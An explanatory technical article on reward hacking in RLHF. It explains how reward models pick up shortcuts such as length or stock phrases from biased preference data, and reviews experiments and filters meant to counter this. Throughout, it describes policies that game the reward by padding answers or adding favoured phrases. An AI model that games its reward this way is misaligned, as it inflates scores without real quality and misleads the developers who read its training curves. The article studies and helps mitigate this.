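# Reward hacking through biases in preference data, and the filters used against it

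## How a reward model learns a shortcut and a policy exploits it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks for which nobody can write down a rule for a good answer, such as explaining a tax form clearly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) sets out three steps. Developers first train a language model until it can follow a user's request. They then collect human preferences between responses and fit a second model, the reward model, which scores any response numerically. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses score higher. Developers today also train on problems where a program can check the answer, but they still use preferences for much of the training on style, tone and format.

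The reward model's score is a proxy for quality, and reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the score without raising the quality. One well-documented cause is bias in the preference data. If the responses people preferred tend to be longer, or to contain a certain phrase more often, the reward model can learn to give higher scores for length or for the phrase itself, and the policy then writes longer responses or uses the phrase more.

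### From comparisons to a score

A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The labeller may be a person or another language model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that these relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Reinforcement learning requires a numerical reward, which a comparison does not provide because it only ranks the two responses.

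Developers usually bridge the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning.

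The reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training adjusts its parameters to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows with the size of the mistake when the order is wrong. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to 1 − σ(chosen score − rejected score), so the pairs that the reward model orders wrongly have the most influence.

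### Why the loss favours a shortcut

The reward model's loss depends only on the preference label and the scores given to the two responses, so it has no term for quality. Any feature that helps predict the label lowers the loss, even if nobody chose a response because of it. A dataset bias is a regularity in the pairs that predicts the label without being a reason for it. A shortcut is a surface feature that the reward model uses in its scoring because of such a bias.

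A stripped-down case makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. Suppose a reward model can detect only whether a response contains some stock phrase, and gives a reward of w if it does and 0 if it does not. Pairs in which both responses contain the phrase, or neither does, have a difference of 0 whatever w is, so they have no effect on w. Among the remaining pairs, let q be the fraction in which the chosen response is the one with the phrase. The loss is then lowest when σ(w) = q, which gives

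w = log(q / (1 − q))

The phrase adds nothing to the reward when q is 50%, about 1 when q is 73%, and about 1.4 when q is 80%. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the equivalent example for length. If the longer response wins 80% of the comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by counting tokens, the word pieces that a language model reads and writes.

A real reward model takes the whole text as input, so the weight on the phrase reflects only what other features don't explain about the labels. If the model could recognise quality perfectly, and labellers cared about nothing else, the phrase would normally get no weight. This commonly fails in two ways. Labellers may themselves favour the feature, a possibility that *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) draws as a causal arrow from the irrelevant feature to the label. Or labellers may judge soundly,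 but on pairs in which the feature always accompanies quality.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always prefers the large box. A reward model can reach zero training error using colour alone, and may then favour a small red box over a large blue one. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that ordinary training cannot always determine whether such a feature affects the preference. For example, suppose the score is a × quality + b × length, and length is always k times quality in the data. Every choice of a and b with the same a + bk then predicts the same labels, so the data cannot show which choice is right.

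Collecting more data does not remove the bias if the new pairs come from the same process. In the phrase example, with q at 73%, a thousand pairs and a million pairs both lead to a reward of about 1, though the million pairs give a more precise estimate. Wang and colleagues distinguish reducible error, which shrinks with more data or a larger model, from irreducible error, which comes from imperfections in the data. They class spurious correlations as irreducible error and add that a bigger dataset may even make reward hacking worse. This last claim seems less certain than the rest, and the argument does not depend on it.

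Random mistakes in the labels are much less of a problem. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained small reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a much larger reward model. The quality the small models could reach kept rising, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The trend held when the labels were drawn at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of them. Such errors average out because they point in different directions, unlike those from a dataset bias.

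Extra data can sometimes help against a shortcut. If the shortcut feature is only correlated with quality, a larger sample will contain more pairs in which the worse response shows more of the feature, and a reward model that can recognise quality may learn from those pairs. But if the model recognises quality poorly, the feature still helps it predict which response is better, and so keeps some weight however large the sample.

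### What the policy does with the score

Once the reward model is fixed, developers train the policy to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's and is zero when the two are identical. The coefficient β sets the weight on this divergence, and the whole second term is called the KL penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

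This objective has an exact solution, which they write as

π(y | x) = (1 / Z) × π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π is the best policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy reweights the reference policy's responses according to their reward. Each extra point of reward multiplies a response's probability relative to the others by e^(1/β), whether the point was earned by a correct explanation or by a shortcut.

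Consider an invented example. In the reference policy 10% of responses contain a certain phrase. The phrase adds 1 to the reward and nothing to the quality, and it occurs equally often in good and bad responses. At β = 0.5 the multiplier is e², or about 7.4, and the share of responses with the phrase becomes

(0.10 × 7.4) / (0.10 × 7.4 + 0.90) ≈ 45%

At β = 0.2, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148, and the share rises to about 94%. The phrase alone then raises the average reward by 0.84, and a developer who watched only the reward curve would mistake the increase for progress.

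The KL penalty offers little protection here because the phrase already appears in 1 in 10 of the reference policy's responses. Putting it in every response would add only log 10, or about 2.3 nats (the unit of KL when using natural logarithms), to the KL divergence. A feature that began at 1 response in 10,000 would add about 9.2 nats. The penalty therefore does least to stop a policy from exploiting features that the reference policy already produces often.

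The phrase's reward, as learned from the data, is log(q / (1 − q)), so the best policy multiplies the odds of the phrase by (q / (1 − q))^(1/β). If the pairs favor the phrase by only 55 to 45, then at β = 0.1 its share of responses rises from 10% to 45%. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes a real case in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

Training without a reward model does not solve the problem. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for the best policy so that developers can train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The policy can still learn any bias in those pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents the same decline in quality under heavy optimisation in methods of this family.

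### Best-of-N and overoptimisation

Best-of-N sampling can create the same pressure without training. A developer draws N responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the phrase outweighs every other difference in score, the selected response contains it whenever at least one of the N samples does. This happens with probability 1 − 0.9^N, which is 34% for N = 4 and 81% for N = 16. When responses also differ a good deal in other ways, the selected response contains the phrase less often, but selection still favors it.

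Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the classic measurements of what happens as this pressure grows. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised against the proxies, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-N, and tracked the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. For best-of-N they could describe the gold score by

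R = d(a − bd), where d = √KL

with a and b as fitted constants. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and beyond d = a/b the policy is worse than the one it started from. The KL of best-of-N follows from N alone, as log N − (N − 1)/N.

In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty behaved like early stopping. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no better with the penalty than without it. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings, but it fits the formula for the best policy, where β sets how far the policy moves and the reward model sets the direction.

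Aouad and colleagues have since extended this work to ask how far a policy can safely be optimized. In their analysis, the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, so a developer should increase K only in proportion to log M. Neither study addresses bias in the labels themselves. The gold model's scores are defined as the truth, so if it overrated long answers, those scores could not reveal the error. Gao and colleagues name the gap between labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work.

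### Where a filter can act

A developer who has found a shortcut can address it in the preference data, in the samples the policy produces during reinforcement learning, or in the finished model's output.

A data filter drops or rebalances preference pairs before reward model training. If it brings q to 50% in the simplified example, the reward model doesn't reward the phrase, and the policy has no incentive to add it. The filter doesn't change the reference policy, so the phrase still appears in 10% of responses. Biases that nobody measured also stay in the data, and dropping pairs discards any other useful information in them.

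A rollout filter drops or penalises rollouts (samples from the policy) that show the feature. It doesn't change the reward model, so near variants of the phrase still earn reward. Suppose another 2% of the reference policy's responses contain a close paraphrase, which also earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.2 and with no filter, the best policy uses the paraphrase in about 16% of responses. If the developer penalises the original phrase until it disappears, the paraphrase rises to about 77%.

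An output filter blocks words at generation time or instructs the model to avoid them. It is quick to apply, but it leaves the shortcut in both the reward model and the policy. If the developer discards every response containing the original phrase and resamples from the unfiltered policy, the paraphrase appears in 77% of what users see. This is the same share as under the penalty, because removing one set of responses doesn't change the proportions among the others.

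Wang and colleagues list several earlier remedies for length bias. Balanced preference datasets act on the data, while length penalties and omitting long outputs act on rollouts. They also list a larger KL penalty, but this limits all change to the policy, so it gives up good reward along with bad. Fixing one shortcut may also shift optimization pressure onto another, the effect that gives *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) its name.

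### Features that are partly informative

The phrase in the example was assumed to be worthless. Length is harder to classify, because a longer answer sometimes does contain more of what the reader needs. Gao and colleagues describe two ways that rewarding length can still go wrong. First, length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. Second, longer answers may really be better across the whole range of lengths in the training data, but the reward model then extends the rule to lengths where it no longer holds.

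Optimising a policy for a partly informative feature tends to make that feature less informative. Among ordinary responses, most long ones may be long because they say more. A policy rewarded for length can add content or repetition, and the formula for the best policy gives more weight to whichever the reference policy already produces more readily. For a model that knows little about the subject, this will often be repetition.

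A filter that removed all reward for length would overcorrect by discarding some real signal. Separating this signal from the bias calls for counterfactual pairs, which are versions of the same response that differ in length and, as far as possible, in nothing else. Wang and colleagues observe that these pairs are very hard to make because cutting a response from length 100 to 50 almost always removes some of its content.

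## Length in three preference datasets

By 2023 many researchers had seen RLHF lengthen models' answers, but most had overlooked or dismissed the change. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained reward models on three public preference datasets, trained policies against them, and tried seven ways to weaken the link between length and reward. Their models are small by today's standards, but later papers on length bias still cite the results.

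### Datasets, models and judges

The WebGPT dataset comes from *WebGPT*, in which Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it to answer questions, nearly all from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Human contractors compared pairs of answers, each with its quoted sources, for accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. Singhal and colleagues used 19,600 of these comparisons, in which answers average 169 tokens.

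Stack consists of technical questions and answers from the Stack Exchange websites. Its labels come from upvotes rather than side-by-side comparisons, on the assumption that the answer with more upvotes is better. The experiments used 100,000 pairs, and the answers averaged 236 tokens.

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) built the RLCD dataset without human judges. They gave a language model the same conversation twice, once with a note asking for a helpful reply and once with a note asking for an unhelpful one, and automatically labelled the first reply as chosen. They kept the wording of the two notes as similar as possible so that the replies would differ in helpfulness and little else. The subset in these experiments has 40,000 pairs, and its replies average only 45 tokens.

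Always guessing that the longer response was chosen is correct for 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of the Stack pairs and 63.1% of the RLCD pairs. This baseline is highest for RLCD despite the care over wording, perhaps because a model asked to be unhelpful tends to write less.

All the policies started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, after supervised training on example answers. Singhal and colleagues trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, for 150 to 200 steps at a KL coefficient β of 0.04. Below, "standard policy" means the policy produced by this procedure without modification.

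Quality was measured as a win rate, the share of 500 held-out prompts on which judges preferred one policy's answer to another's, so 50% is a tie. The judges were 12 simulated annotators from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, which run on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an older OpenAI model. AlpacaFarm's developers had found that the panel agreed well with people. With 500 comparisons, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a win rate of 48% could easily be a tie.

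The more serious difficulty is that GPT-4, like human judges, tends to favour longer answers in such comparisons, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. When a longer answer wins, this bias may be part of the reason. A win or tie for a shorter answer is more convincing.

### How much of the reward gain was length

The standard policy's answers averaged 230 tokens on WebGPT, up from 100 for the reference policy. The average rose from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The Stack answers would probably have grown further without the limit of about 256 tokens per answer.

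Some of the added text is padding. In one WebGPT sample, the question is why adults don't roll out of bed. The reference policy wrote one sentence about muscle memory. The standard policy wrote seven sentences, suggested medication for people who move in their sleep, and concluded that staying in bed was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. In another sample, the longer answer is also better. Asked which mixture a magnet could separate, the reference policy picked paper cups and plastic cups, while the standard policy picked iron nails and aluminium nails.

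To separate length from everything else, Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the two policies within each bin. They then computed the following ratio:

share of gain not due to length = Σ w_b × (standard mean in bin b − reference mean in bin b) / (standard mean overall − reference mean overall)

Here the means are average rewards, and w_b is the share of all responses, from both policies, that fall in bin b. Suppose short answers earn a reward of 0 and long answers earn 1, both before and after training, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises by 0.6, but the average within each bin stays the same, so the ratio is zero.

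On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that (2%) was a gain at fixed length. The share was 27% on RLCD (0.25 out of 0.94) and 53% on Stack (0.48 out of 0.89). With β at 0.12, which keeps the policy closer to its starting point, the share on WebGPT rose to 15%, but mainly because the total gain shrank to 0.20.

Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher figure on Stack. Technical answers may call for features other than length, or the policy may have had little room to write more, since its answers started close to the length limit. If the limit is the reason, the 53% doesn't show that the Stack reward model was better.

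The method also attributes to length everything that comes with it, including extra facts. A policy that gave fuller, and therefore longer, answers could get a ratio near zero. The 2% on WebGPT therefore shows that the policy learned almost no way to raise its reward without writing more, though the additional text may still have been useful.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues next removed the reward model altogether and trained policies on a formula that ignores what the answer says:

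R(y) = 1 − |length(y) / N − 1|

The reward is highest at a target length N and falls evenly on both sides. N was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 120 for RLCD, and training still included the KL penalty.

| Win rate against the reference policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard policy (learned reward) | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Policy trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
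| Longest of 8 reference answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The formula nearly matched the learned reward, and on WebGPT its answers averaged only 118 tokens, about half the length of the standard policy's. The length-only policy won 48% of direct comparisons with the standard policy on both WebGPT and RLCD, but only 43% on Stack, a statistically significant loss. On Stack, the standard policy had apparently learned something useful besides length from its reward model, although this doesn't show in the win rates against the reference policy.

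The judges' preference for long answers cannot fully explain these results. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of 8 answers from the reference policy gave even longer text, averaging 141 tokens, but the judges didn't prefer it. Singhal and colleagues infer that training on length improves answers in some way that selecting long ones does not, but they don't identify how. Picking the longest answer may favour rambling ones, while training towards a moderate target may mostly eliminate answers too short to be useful. The KL penalty also matters, since without it the RLCD answers grew to 163 tokens and their win rate against the reference policy dropped from 64% to 51%.

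These results don't prove that the human labels were wrong, because answers of the right length are often more informative. But a formula that uses only length does about as well as the reward model on two of the three datasets, so beating the starting model 58% of the time is weak evidence that a reward model has learned much about content.

### Changing the reinforcement learning

Four of the seven remedies changed the reinforcement learning, not the reward model. Singhal and colleagues raised β from 0.04 to 0.12, since keeping the policy closer to the reference policy should also keep its outputs closer to the reference policy's in length. They also tried reward scaling, a common way to stabilise training, which subtracts a running average from the reward and divides the result by a running standard deviation.

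The other two remedies target length directly. One omits any rollout more than 24 tokens longer than the reference policy's typical answer, and puts a randomly chosen rollout from the same batch in its place. The other is a length penalty, which adjusts the reward by

s × (1 − length / N)

where s is the recent standard deviation of the reward and N is roughly the reference policy's average length. An answer of average length gets no adjustment, and one twice as long loses a full standard deviation.

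The table gives each policy's average length in tokens and its win rate against the standard policy.

| Remedy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard policy) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Larger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Omitting long rollouts | 127, 48% | did not converge | did not converge |
| Length penalty | did not converge | did not converge | 72, 44% |

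In the runs that did not converge, the reward did not rise during training. This is unsurprising for the length penalty on WebGPT, where almost all the available reward came from length and the penalty cancelled it. The same explanation doesn't fit Stack, where about half the gain had come from factors other than length. Stricter length constraints generally made convergence worse.

Every run that converged still produced longer answers than the reference policy and earned less reward than the standard policy. When Singhal and colleagues repeated the analysis by length bin, they found much the same pattern. The remedies limited how much the policy could lengthen its answers, but the reward model still rewarded longer answers, and the policy did not raise its reward in other ways.

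The WebGPT results also show a fairly clear case of reward hacking. Reward scaling and omission both produced answers about 100 tokens shorter than the standard policy's, and the judges rated all three about equal. The standard policy's average reward was 0.25, against −0.05 with reward scaling and −0.13 with omission. The extra 100 tokens therefore raised the reward with no detectable gain in quality, even according to judges who probably lean towards longer answers. On Stack and RLCD, by contrast, every remedy that converged did significantly worse than the standard policy.

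### Why a mild imbalance becomes a strong bias

Singhal and colleagues measured how strongly the reward models relied on length by sampling answers in sets of 8 and calculating the within-prompt correlation between length and reward. The correlation averaged 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.67 on RLCD and 0.55 on Stack. Baselines of 55.7% to 63.1% seem too close to chance to explain such large effects, and the dataset with the mildest imbalance, WebGPT, produced the strongest correlation.

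This is because the WebGPT reward model had learned little besides length. It picked the chosen response in 61.5% of held-out pairs, only 6 percentage points better than a baseline that always picks the longer response. The margin was about 10 points on Stack and 17 on RLCD.

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the reward is a × length + b × content, where the two features are independent and have the same spread. The correlation between length and reward is then

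a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 0.3 and b = 1, the correlation is 0.29. If the reward model learns less about content, so that b is also 0.3, the correlation rises to 0.71 even though the weight on length hasn't changed. A weak preference for length can therefore dominate the score when the reward model has learned little else.

Singhal and colleagues found further evidence for this by following individual pairs through training. They trained reward models for five passes through the data and recorded the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's for every pair. They ignored the first pass because it was noisy and used the average of the other four as a measure of confidence. For most pairs the average was close to zero, so the reward model had learned hardly anything from them.

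In the overwhelming majority of high-confidence pairs, the longer response was the chosen one. Where the reward model was confidently wrong, the chosen response was usually the shorter one. So the model was confident mainly when the two responses differed in length, and it got the label right when the length rule did. In a revised abstract submitted in July 2024, Singhal and colleagues name reward models as the dominant source of length bias and call them "non-robust and easily influenced" by biases in the data.

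This pattern is good evidence that the reward models used length, but weaker evidence about why they did. Any model that scored responses by length would be most confident on these same pairs, however it learned to do so.

Reinforcement learning then amplifies the bias, as in the stock-phrase example. If a reward model could only tell long responses from short ones, and the long response won 55.7% of long-short pairs, the best policy at β = 0.04 would multiply the odds of a long response by (0.557 / 0.443)^25, or about 300. A run of 200 steps may increase the odds by much less.

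If this account is right, reward models that learn more about content should depend less on length. A newer dataset, *PIKA* (2025), is consistent with this. A reward model scored five candidate responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The longest response scored highest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance, and the correlation between length and reward was 0.31. This correlation pools responses to different prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.72 on WebGPT.

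### Changing the preference data

The other three remedies changed the pairs before reward model training.

Length balancing sorts pairs into 10-token bins by how much longer the chosen response is than the rejected one. If the chosen response is about 20 tokens longer in 800 pairs and about 20 tokens shorter in 600, the filter randomly drops 200 of the 800. It evens out the counts for every other length difference in the same way. Always guessing that the longer response was chosen is then right only half the time.

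The measurements of individual pairs motivated confidence-based truncation, in which Singhal and colleagues ranked the pairs by confidence and kept the middle half. If a small group of easy pairs was teaching the reward model to rely on length, removing them might help.

Random pairing adds data instead of removing it. Each new pair labels a prompt's own rejected response as chosen and a chosen response to some other prompt as rejected. The off-topic response may be better written, so the reward model has to learn relevance to predict the label. The new pairs probably also counter length bias directly, because responses chosen in the original data tend to be longer and the new pairs label them as rejected. Singhal and colleagues added 25% more data this way and got similar results with 50%.

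In the table, accuracy is measured on held-out pairs, correlation is between length and reward within each prompt, and win rate is against the standard policy.

| Dataset | Remedy | Accuracy | Correlation | Policy's length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | None | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | – |
| | Length balancing | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
| | Truncation | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
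| | Random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack | None | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | – |
| | Length balancing | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| | Truncation | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
| | Random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | None | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | – |
| | Length balancing | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| | Truncation | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |
| | Random pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

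Truncation did worst overall. On WebGPT it barely reduced the correlation, which suggests that the easy pairs were not the only source of the bias. On Stack it reduced the correlation more, but the reward model's accuracy fell to 59.5%, about the same as always choosing the longer response. When Singhal and colleagues removed the middle of the RLCD data, the pattern of confidence kept its shape. When they removed the easy pairs instead, confidence fell towards zero, as if the model had lost most of what it could learn from.

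Length balancing had a different result on each dataset. On WebGPT it slightly reversed the length bias, but the resulting reward model was only a little more accurate than chance, and Singhal and colleagues left that model out of their policy comparison. Its accuracy was probably low because the model could learn little from the data besides length. Lack of data is probably not the main reason, since balancing would have removed only about 11% of the pairs if the imbalance ran in the same direction in every bin.

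Balancing worked on Stack. The policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than even the reference policy's 203, and they beat the standard policy's much longer answers 57% of the time. This is the strongest result among the seven remedies, because the shorter answers won even though the judges probably favour length. The reward model's accuracy dropped by 8 points, though some of this drop may be harmless. If the held-out pairs also favour longer responses, a reward model that ignores length will score lower on them even if it judges content equally well.

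On RLCD, balancing left the correlation at 0.62. Singhal and colleagues don't explain this result, which differs from the simplified example, where a balanced dataset gave the stock phrase no reward. The reward model may have been rewarding something that longer replies tend to contain more of, such as specific suggestions. Balancing the lengths would not remove that reward, and should not if the suggestions make replies more helpful. A high correlation with length is therefore not enough to show that a reward model uses length as a shortcut.

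Later work has found other problems with balancing. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments from 2025 in which balancing lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favour the longer response. Developers still use the method, sometimes with other corrections. For example, *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines it with a length penalty in the reward model's loss. The slight reversal on WebGPT was also an early sign of overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (2026) documents the same problem in some state-of-the-art reward models, which penalise verbosity.

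Random pairing was the only remedy that reduced the reward models' correlation with length on all three datasets without lowering their accuracy on any of them. The results for the policies were less consistent. On WebGPT, the answers were 91 tokens shorter than the standard policy's and about as good. On Stack, they were better, with a win rate of 58%, but no shorter. On RLCD, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy's answers were longer than the standard policy's (112 tokens against 94) and lost to them 56% of the time.

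## Correcting a reward model for length

Singhal and colleagues' remedies changed either the preference pairs or the reinforcement learning. Later researchers have tried to correct the reward model itself, either during training or by adjusting its scores afterward. Most of these corrections reduce the correlation between length and reward. Whether they also help the policy depends on whether one measures that correlation across all responses or among responses to the same prompt.

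### A separate output for length

The last layer of a reward model normally multiplies a vector of features, h, by a vector of weights to produce one score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave this layer two weight vectors, or heads, one for quality and one for length:

r_Q = w_Q · h and r_L = w_L · h

The total reward is r_Q + r_L, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to this total. That loss alone would not determine which head learns what, so they added two terms:

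length loss = |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)

orthogonality loss = |w_Q · w_L|

Here ρ is the Pearson correlation over the responses in a training batch. The length loss reaches its minimum of −1 when r_L increases linearly with the token count and r_Q is uncorrelated with it. The orthogonality loss pushes the two heads to use different directions in the feature vector. Normalising the weights prevents w_Q from being set to zero, which would satisfy both terms without training the quality head.

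After training the reward model, the developer discards r_L and trains the policy on r_Q alone. In the earlier example, where the reward is a × quality + b × length, the length head is meant to capture the second term.

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model this way on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The correlation between r_Q and length was −0.03 on held-out responses. Accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though the longer response was chosen in 66% of the test pairs and the quality head could no longer use length to predict the choice.

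The results look less favorable when the test pairs are split by length. Accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when the chosen response was the longer one, and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% when it was the shorter one, which is still below chance. Pairs with a shorter chosen response may simply be harder to judge, but the length loss could also be responsible. As Chen and colleagues write it, the loss takes one correlation over the chosen responses in a batch and another over the rejected ones, and most responses in each group answer different prompts. It never directly compares the lengths of two answers to the same prompt, so the reward model could still have some preference for the longer one.

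Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge the resulting policies, but GPT-4 itself prefers long answers. To account for this, they trained many policies with different settings, plotted each one's GPT-4 score against its average length, and compared the best scores at each length. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's policies scored higher than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, even though the search over ordinary policies was larger and included length penalties and reward caps. The result held for PPO and for ReMax, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm. In a small study, eight college students also preferred ODIN's answers to those of ordinary policies with a similar average length. Because these comparisons match length, they are better evidence of improved content than a plain win rate.

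The method still treats length as pure bias, so it also discards whatever real signal length carries.

### Subtracting a fitted curve

ODIN requires training a new reward model, but a correction proposed by Huang and colleagues (2025) needs only a set of responses with their lengths and rewards. It uses LOESS, a standard way of drawing a smooth curve through scattered points. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues tested a version of this correction, which they describe in *Reward Bias Substitution*.

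To find the height of the curve at some length, the procedure takes the third of the responses closest to that length and fits a line through their rewards, giving the nearest responses the most weight. It then repeats the fit three times with less weight on outliers. Doing this at every length gives a curve m, which estimates the typical reward at each length. The corrected reward is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − γ × m(length(y))

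With γ = 1, the method subtracts the whole curve. If responses typically score 2 at about 100 tokens and 3.5 at about 400, a 400-token response loses 1.5 points relative to a 100-token one. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, the curve can fit a bias that levels off at long lengths.

Subtracting the whole curve makes sense only if answers of different lengths are about equally good on average. Huang and colleagues included γ so users could adjust the correction where the method's assumptions fail, and found that a value near 1.4 worked best on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

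### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues took a different approach in *One Bias After Another*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They looked for length inside the reward model, in the feature vector h that it computes just before the final score. They first ran pairs of long and short answers to the same questions through the model, then took the difference between the two average vectors:

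p = (mean of h for long answers − mean of h for short answers), rescaled to length 1

This vector p is the length direction. For any new response, the method removes the part of h that lies along p and passes the rest to the final layer:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

If the final layer is linear with weights w, the corrected reward works out as

r′ = r − (p · h)(w · p)

The factor p · h measures the response's length as the model represents it, and w · p measures how much the final layer rewards that represented length. The correction lowers the reward for verbose responses when w · p is positive and raises it when w · p is negative, so the developer doesn't need to know in advance whether the model rewards long answers or short ones.

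The method assumes that one direction carries most of the information about length. Fein and colleagues checked this by training a linear classifier to tell long answers from short ones using h. Its AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was between 0.84 and 1.00 on the five reward models they studied. After they removed the direction this classifier had found, a new classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.66 on four of the models. On the fifth, a small model from Skywork, it still reached 0.77, so that model probably represents length along several directions.

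### Newer reward models that penalise length

One of the five models is an older one from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa. The other four are newer and were at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Three of these come from Skywork's second series of reward models and one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

Fein and colleagues tested them on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They used a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write a wrong answer and a correct answer to each problem. The wrong answers averaged 184 words and the correct ones 171. The same model then rewrote the correct answers to be two to three times longer, averaging 477 words. A reward model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer has been lengthened. The table shows how often the correct answer scored higher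 in each case.

| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, length direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones of similar length. It scored 83.7% on long answers because its preference for length happened to favour the correct answer. Removing the length direction eliminated this effect.

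The newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI's model scored the wrong answer above the correct one 19% of the time when the correct answer was short, and 44% of the time when it was long. Fein and colleagues link this overcorrection to the training data, which the developers had curated to eliminate a preference for verbosity. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways that could explain the bias. The underlying language model probably matters too, because the three Skywork models share a training pipeline, yet the gap between their error rates for short and long answers ranges from 7.5 to 13.9 percentage points.

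A reward model could reasonably score a correct 477-word answer to a school maths problem below a correct 171-word one, since the longer answer is arguably worse, but not below a wrong answer. Some of the rewritten answers may also contain new mistakes, which would explain part of the gap.

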